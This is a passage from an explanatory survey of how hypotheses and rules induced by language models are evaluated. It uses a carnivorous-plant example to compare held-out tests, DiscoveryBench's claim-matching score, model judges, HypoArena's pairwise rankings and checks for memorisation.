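Held-out examples test what coverage leaves out, which is whether a rule works beyond the evidence. Suppose the tester keeps back the bladderwort, which is carnivorous and has traps, and an oak, which is neither carnivorous nor equipped with traps:

| Rule | The three passages | Bladderwort | Oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3 of 3 | Right | No prediction |
| False | 3 of 3 | Right | Wrong |
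| Narrow | 1 or 3 of 3 | No prediction | No prediction |
| Reworded | 3 of 3 | Right | No prediction |
| List of the three plants | 3 of 3 | No prediction | No prediction |

Testing on the bladderwort shows that the list and the narrow rule fail, as long as the tester gives no credit for a missing prediction. It cannot distinguish the good rule from the false one, because both predict a trap. Testing more carnivorous plants would not help, because the two rules disagree only about plants that are not carnivorous, so the tester needs to include at least one of those.

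Two rules will tie if the test contains no case on which they differ. If they disagree on 10% of all cases, a test of one random case has a 90% chance of missing the difference. With ten random cases the chance falls to 35% (0.9¹⁰), and with thirty it falls to 4%. These figures assume the tester draws the cases at random from everything the rules cover. If the held-out cases come from the same narrow source as the evidence, adding more may not help.

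In the list puzzles, passing one held-out example is weak evidence that a program follows the true rule. In about 16% of Parab and colleagues' trials, no program reproduced all the examples the model had seen, yet at least one of the best programs passed the held-out example. Those programs failed on at least one seen example, so they could not have followed the true rule. As a result, slightly more trials succeeded on the held-out example (62.0%) than on the seen ones (61.2%).

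Testing the rule takes even more cases because it includes the word "probably", which makes it a claim about what share of carnivorous plants have traps. To estimate that share to within ten percentage points, a tester may need about 100 plants chosen at random. DEER has no held-out cases, so someone would have to collect them separately for each of its 200 rules.

### Comparing rules part by part

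A capable language model can recognise that "carnivorous" and "eats animals" mean much the same thing, so researchers now often use one to compare a rule with a reference. *DiscoveryBench* (2024) sets out an unusually detailed procedure. Each of its 264 main tasks comes from published research and gives a system some tables of data and a question, such as how urban land use affected the spread of introduced plants in Catalonia. The system answers with a hypothesis. GPT-4 then splits both this hypothesis and the reference into smaller claims, and each claim into three parts:

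- the context, meaning the cases to which the claim applies
- the variables it connects
- the relationship between them

GPT-4 pairs up claims whose contexts it considers equivalent. The score, from 0 to 100, is

score = context F1 × average over the pairs of (variable F1 × relationship score)

The relationship earns 100 for an exact match, 50 if it is broader than the reference but includes it, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the reference is that a product becomes more popular with age among men under 20 and less popular with age among men over 40. A system that finds only the first half gives one context, which is correct, but misses the other. Its context F1 is 2/3, and if the rest is exact it scores 67. If it outputs only that popularity "depends on" age among men under 20, it scores 33.

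In the plant example, GPT-4 might take "carnivorous plants" as the context, "having a trapping structure" as the variable and "usually true" as the relationship. The good and reworded rules then score 100. The false rule is about all plants and the narrow rule is about flytraps, so both have the wrong context and score 0. Unlike the earlier measures, this one scores all four rules correctly.

This success depends on how the judge, GPT-4, splits the sentence. It could also treat "plants" as the context, and "being carnivorous" and "having a trap" as two variables. The narrow rule would then have the right context and one of the two variables, and might score as much as 50.

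The score also depends on the reference. "If a plant is carnivorous, then it probably lures its prey" is a reasonable rule from the passages on pitcher plants and sundews, but it would score 0 because it concerns a different variable from the reference. DiscoveryBench avoids most such cases by asking questions with only one intended answer. For the plants, "What structure do carnivorous plants usually have?" would be such a question, but it would also give away half the rule.

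The penalty for a broader relationship is consistent with DEER's reward for generality, because the two concern different kinds of breadth. DEER rewards a rule for covering more cases, as "Carnivorous plants have traps" covers more plants than a rule about flytraps while being just as definite. The penalty is for a rule that covers the same plants but says less about them, such as "Being carnivorous affects whether a plant has a trap."

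### How reliable the judges are

*GenoMAS* (2025), a paper on a system for analysing genetic data, calls the DiscoveryBench score noisy and warns that scores from different judge models are not comparable. It averages three runs of the judge for each task. The noise and the differences between judges make progress on the benchmark hard to measure. The best system in the 2024 paper, which could retry after receiving its score, scored 24.5. The benchmark later became part of *AstaBench* (2025), a suite of tests for research agents. In *Agentics 2.0*, Gliozzo, Lee and Defosse (2026) give 33.7 as the best reported score there. They judged their own system with GPT-4o instead of the original version of GPT-4.

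Parab and colleagues' judge rejected 45.4% of the programs that had passed the held-out example, but they did not measure how often those rejections were wrong. If the judge rejected one in ten correct programs and never accepted an incorrect one, about 39% of the programs would actually be incorrect. An error rate of that size would not change their conclusion.

When good rules are rare, as they are among new scientific claims, a larger share of the rules a judge accepts will be bad, even if its error rate stays the same. For example, if only one rule in ten is good and the judge classifies 90% of both good and bad rules correctly, half of the rules it accepts will be bad.

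### Judging hypotheses before the answer is known

A reference answer is least useful when the evidence supports several good hypotheses, as it often does at the start of an investigation. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, July 2026) introduced HypoArena, a benchmark of 988 such cases from biomedicine, machine learning, social science, finance, computer failures and accident investigation. A model made each case from a finished paper or report by reconstructing what was known before anyone had drawn a conclusion. For an accident, it kept the timeline, instrument readings and maintenance records but removed the investigators' findings. For a scientific paper, it added background from earlier literature. A second step checked each case for clues to the answer and sent back any that contained them. Experts examined 60 cases and passed 92%.

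Fifteen models then proposed hypotheses, with the evidence for each or a plan for testing it. The researchers judged the results in two ways. In the arena, a model judge, Seed 2.0 Pro, saw two anonymous sets of hypotheses for the same case and chose the better one. It judged every pair twice, with the order swapped, because judges can favour whichever answer they see first. A statistical model turned the results into ratings, much like those in chess. If two competitors have strengths *a* and *b*, the chance that the first wins is

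P(first wins) = a / (a + b + θ√(ab))

where θ allows for ties. With strengths of 4 and 1 and θ = 1, the stronger competitor wins 57% of the time, ties 29% and loses 14%.

For the second method, the judge scored each set on its own from 1 to 5, using a written rubric. The rubric covers how well the hypotheses fit the context, how far they go beyond restating it, and how well the evidence supports them. Where a case allows several hypotheses, it also covers their range, distinctness and usefulness.

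The two methods often disagreed about the order. Each model competed twice, once answering directly and once with a set of structured analysis techniques. The hypotheses from the original documents also took part anonymously, which made 31 competitors:

| Competitor | Arena rank | Rubric rank | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with techniques | 1 | 4 | 4.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 5 | 4.69 |
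| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6 | 4.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 2 | 4.73 |
| Hypotheses from the original documents | 8 | 1 | 4.85 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with techniques | 17 | 24 | 4.23 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 23 | 13 | 4.46 |

Only three of the 31 competitors kept the same rank. This overstates the disagreement, because many rubric scores are almost equal and a tiny difference can move a competitor several places. Kimi K2.5 was near the bottom under both methods.

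Zhong and colleagues prefer the arena to the rubric for two reasons. The stronger one is that the rubric left little room to distinguish a good hypothesis from an excellent one, since in the scientific fields the judge gave a score of 4 or more in at least 95% of its assessments. The other is that arena ratings spread over 345 to 490 points in each field, while rubric scores spread over less than one. This comparison means little because a rating point is an arbitrary unit. Multiplying every rating by ten would increase the spread without separating the models any better.

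They also had experts make 1,500 pairwise comparisons in three of the fields. The experts and the judge ranked about 95% of pairs of models in the same order overall (a Kendall correlation of 0.90), but only about 77% in biomedicine (0.53). Because the experts also compared hypotheses in pairs, this agreement is better evidence for the choice of judge than for using the arena instead of the rubric.

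A second judge, MiMo V2 Pro, ranked the models in nearly the same order as the first, although the two judges agreed on only 66.3% of individual comparisons. Many unreliable verdicts can therefore produce a stable ranking of models, but a single verdict is still an unreliable way to choose between two hypotheses.

Neither method scores a hypothesis on whether it is right, even though the outcome of many cases is known. When the models answered directly, the hypotheses from three of them beat those from the original documents. The models' hypotheses may have been better starting points given the context, or only more persuasive. GPT-5.4 also prepared the cases and the reference hypotheses, which might have given it an advantage when its own hypotheses were compared.

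A judge that knows some botany should prefer the good and reworded plant rules to the false and narrow ones. But pairwise ranking is only relative, so if the false and narrow rules were the only ones compared, one of them would still come first.

### Remembering instead of inducing

None of these measures can show whether a model induced the good rule from the three passages or remembered it from training. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know how well the model would do on a subject nobody has written about, but not to someone who only wants a true rule.

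One way to check whether a model inferred a rule from the data or remembered it is to withhold the data. On DiscoveryBench, Llama 3 scored 11.5 when given only the question and a description of the data, and between 11.5 and 13.5 when given the data too. A preview version of GPT-4 scored 4.7 without the data and between 13.9 and 16.3 with them, so it seems to have used them. GPT-4o scored zero without the data because it declined to guess, so that score doesn't show what it remembered.

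Llama's score without data may not come from memory either. *GenoMAS* points out that many DiscoveryBench questions name the variables and sometimes even the direction of the relationship, so a model can do well by turning the question into a statement. One asks how socioeconomic status affects women's completion of college compared with men's, and a model that answers "more strongly" has a good chance of being right without remembering any study. The test therefore measures how much the evidence adds, but it doesn't show why a model succeeds without it.

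Another remedy is to invent the facts. If plants on an imaginary planet are poisonous whenever they have purple leaves, no encyclopedia contains the rule. The train puzzles also use invented rules, such as that trains with a red car go east. Invented facts make it unlikely that a model is remembering a particular rule, but it can still recognise a familiar type of puzzle. They also remove the background knowledge that people use to choose between rules. A botanist would immediately reject a false rule about real plants, but nobody can do that for an imaginary planet, so these tasks leave out part of what makes induction from real text difficult.

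Researchers can also plant a rule in realistic data, as in 903 extra tasks in DiscoveryBench. A language model chose a subject, such as ancient architecture, then wrote a hypothesis about it and formulas to generate matching data. The researchers added random errors and removed some values. Because the rule is known, grading is easier than with real research. But one language model might guess a plausible rule written by another, and the researchers tested models without the data only on the real tasks. HypoBench's reversed rules, such as a college that prefers applicants with an F in maths, protect better against guessing, because a model that relies on what it learned in training will get them wrong.

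The third remedy is to use cases newer than the model's training data. HypoArena's biomedical papers appeared between July 2025 and April 2026, and its accident reports in 2025 or later. However, many of the models it tested came out in 2026, so their training data could include some of the older sources. A report published in 2025 may also concern an accident that newspapers covered years earlier. Zhong and colleagues set no date limit for reports of computer failures because they considered such reports unlikely to appear word for word in training data. But a model can reproduce the cause of a famous failure without reproducing the exact words of the report.

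A model can also recall an old rule when given new facts. The study showing that *Saxifraga candelabrum* is carnivorous appeared in 2026, so a model trained earlier could not have read it. But if that model saw a passage about the plant and wrote that carnivorous plants have traps, it could still be remembering the rule from older books. To rule out recall, the rule itself must have been first published after the model was trained. Even then, the test works only until newer models train on that rule, whereas a program can generate new planted rules at any time.

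### Which measure tests what

DEER's four criteria can be used to compare these measures, but a rule can meet all four and still be of little use. Yang and colleagues examined 100 rules that had passed their filters and found that some were correct but uninformative, such as "if a land is green, then it probably contains forests". Others had little to do with the evidence. For example, the system was given facts about the depth and shape of the Mariana Trench and generated a rule that deeper places may contain something strange and interesting.

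In the table, "through the reference" means that a measure tests a criterion only to the extent that the reference rule meets it. The last row describes a human or model judging each criterion separately, as the first author did for DEERLET.

| Measure | Consistent with the facts | True of the world | More general than the facts | Not trivial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR, WRecall and GREEN | Weakly, through the reference | Weakly, through the reference | Weakly, through the reference | Weakly, through the reference |
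| Observation coverage | Yes | No | No | Only if the rule must make predictions |
| Coverage after renaming | Yes | No | Partly, by exposing lists | Only if the rule must make predictions |
| Held-out accuracy | No | For cases like those held back | Yes, for the same cases | Only if the rule must make predictions |
| DiscoveryBench matching | Through the reference | Through the reference | Through the reference | Through the reference |
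| HypoArena ranking | Compared with rivals | No | Partly, compared with rivals | Compared with rivals |
| Separate verdict on each criterion | Yes | As far as the judge knows | Yes | Yes |
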